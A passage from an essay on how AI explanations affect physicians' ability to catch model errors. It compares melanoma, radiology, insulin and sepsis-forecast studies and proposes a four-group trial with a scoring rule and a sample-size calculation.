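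The list of five diagnoses did much worse, even though physicians use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right one appeared further down. A list may make the first entry look as if it was chosen after careful comparison. But the formats failed on different cases, so the list's mistakes may have been harder to spot. Researchers should check whether a display of six organ scores gives the same impression of thoroughness.

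In both experiments, a wrong answer came with whatever explanation the model produced. Researchers can also keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test with ten cases. Clinicians first chose an insulin dose without the AI, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw that dose with a false explanation. The researchers created the false explanation by shuffling the contributions among the features, and they didn't tell the clinicians.

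Shuffling the explanations can reveal whether clinicians read them or merely feel reassured by their presence. But experts had checked that the shuffled explanations didn't match any plausible patient, which makes them easier to catch than a real model's mistakes. A forecaster's errors would usually look plausible, such as a predicted creatinine of 1.1 when the real value is 1.6.

### Why the results differ

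Part of the difference is probably that some explanations leave more for the physician to interpret. A highlighted area on a scan shows where the model found something but not what it found. Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The explanations shown to dermatologists named the feature and marked its location, so a dermatologist could look there and decide whether the feature was present.

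Forecast values would also be easy to read, but physicians couldn't check them the way they can check a reported irregular border against the photograph. Tomorrow's urine output can't be observed yet, so a physician can only judge whether the forecast fits today's chart. The gain in the melanoma experiment may therefore not carry over to forecasts. Physicians might still catch a forecast that rests on a faulty reading, as with the blocked catheter, but they would have little chance of catching one that was wrong because the patient started to bleed overnight.

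The kind of error matters too. Jabbour's team made a model fail systematically, whereas no one chose the mistakes GPT-4 made. A physician might learn to recognize a systematic failure after several cases, but three biased cases mixed with three ordinary ones give little opportunity for that. None of these experiments tested what physicians learn from using the same model every day for weeks.

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Sivaraman and colleagues found that explanations raised confidence without changing agreement, and the radiology trial found higher accuracy without better detection of errors. Both patterns can occur in the same group of physicians, because an explanation might make them more confident in all their decisions and slightly more willing to follow good advice, but just as likely to miss a mistake.

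### A trial of the forecast display

Researchers could test Staniek and colleagues' claim by showing each group of physicians the same predictions in a different format. One forecaster and one version of the Sepsis-3 rule would produce all the labels, so no group would receive better advice than another. Every physician would see the patient's full first-day chart.

For the 75-year-old man, the screens might look like this. The attributions are invented for illustration.

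| Group | What the screen adds to the chart |
|---|---|
| Chart only | Nothing |
| Label alone | Sepsis expected tomorrow |
| Label with attributions | Sepsis expected tomorrow. Most influential today: afternoon urine readings, low blood pressure, Glasgow score |
| Label with forecasts | Sepsis expected tomorrow. Urine output 1,095 → 150 mL, kidney score 0 → 4, other organ scores unchanged |

If the catheter was blocked and the chart recorded the blockage, a physician might catch the mistake from either of the last two screens. The attributions point to the faulty readings, and the forecast shows an implausible result. It isn't obvious which screen would work better, so the trial needs both.

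The attributions should come from a method that removes whole inputs, such as SHAP, rather than a gradient method. Both explanations should be about the same length. In the radiology trial, the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the plain ones only 63.

Each physician would stay in one group and judge 24 patients. If the same physicians used every format, those who had seen the forecasts first might keep thinking about urine output when they later saw only a label. The researchers should draw the 24 patients from a much larger pool, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases.

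The wrong forecasts should be mistakes the forecaster actually made. Researchers could choose 16 patients with correct labels and eight whose labels were wrong because of a forecast: four false alarms and four missed cases. A random sample wouldn't work well because most of the sepsis alarms from the 2025 multimodal system were false, so a physician who rejected every alarm without reading the explanation would usually be right. All groups should receive the same information about the model's past accuracy.

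Some forecasting errors are impossible to foresee. Before the trial, a few intensive care specialists could read each chart alongside the next day's results and mark the errors that had a clue in the first day's data. The main analysis would use those errors, and the others would show whether physicians became suspicious of forecasts at random.

For each patient, physicians would say whether they expected the Sepsis-3 criteria to be met the next day. Counting only the wrong labels they rejected would reward a physician who rejected everything, so the score should subtract the right labels they rejected:

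```
score = share of wrong labels rejected − share of right labels rejected
```

A physician who rejects six of the eight wrong labels and four of the 16 right ones scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Accepting every label or rejecting every label scores 0. The chart-only group has no label to reject, but the researchers can compare its predictions with the later record to see whether any of the screens improved on the physicians' own judgment.

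The label can also be right when a forecast is wrong, for instance if the kidneys fail as predicted but the platelets fall unexpectedly. Physicians in every group should therefore also predict whether each organ will get better, get worse or stay the same. If those who saw the forecasts repeated the model's mistakes more often than those who saw only the label, the familiar units would have made the errors more persuasive. The researchers should record trust and confidence separately, not as substitutes for these scores.

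Another group of physicians could see forecasts from a different patient with the same label, much as the insulin researchers shuffled their explanations. If this group accepted the label as readily as physicians who saw the correct forecasts, the presence of numbers would matter more to them than the numbers' values.

The trial would not have to be enormous. Suppose physicians reject half of the wrong labels when they see the label alone, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. With eight wrong labels each, and some physicians more skeptical than others, individual rejection rates might have a standard deviation of about 0.23. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, allowing for two main comparisons (forecasts against the label alone and forecasts against attributions), the number of physicians needed in each group is:

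```
n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × 0.23² / 0.15² ≈ 45
```

The four groups in the table would need about 180 physicians, more than the 101 in the radiology trial but well under half of the 457 clinicians in Jabbour's. The score that also counts wrongly rejected labels varies more between physicians, so researchers would need a small pilot to set the final number.
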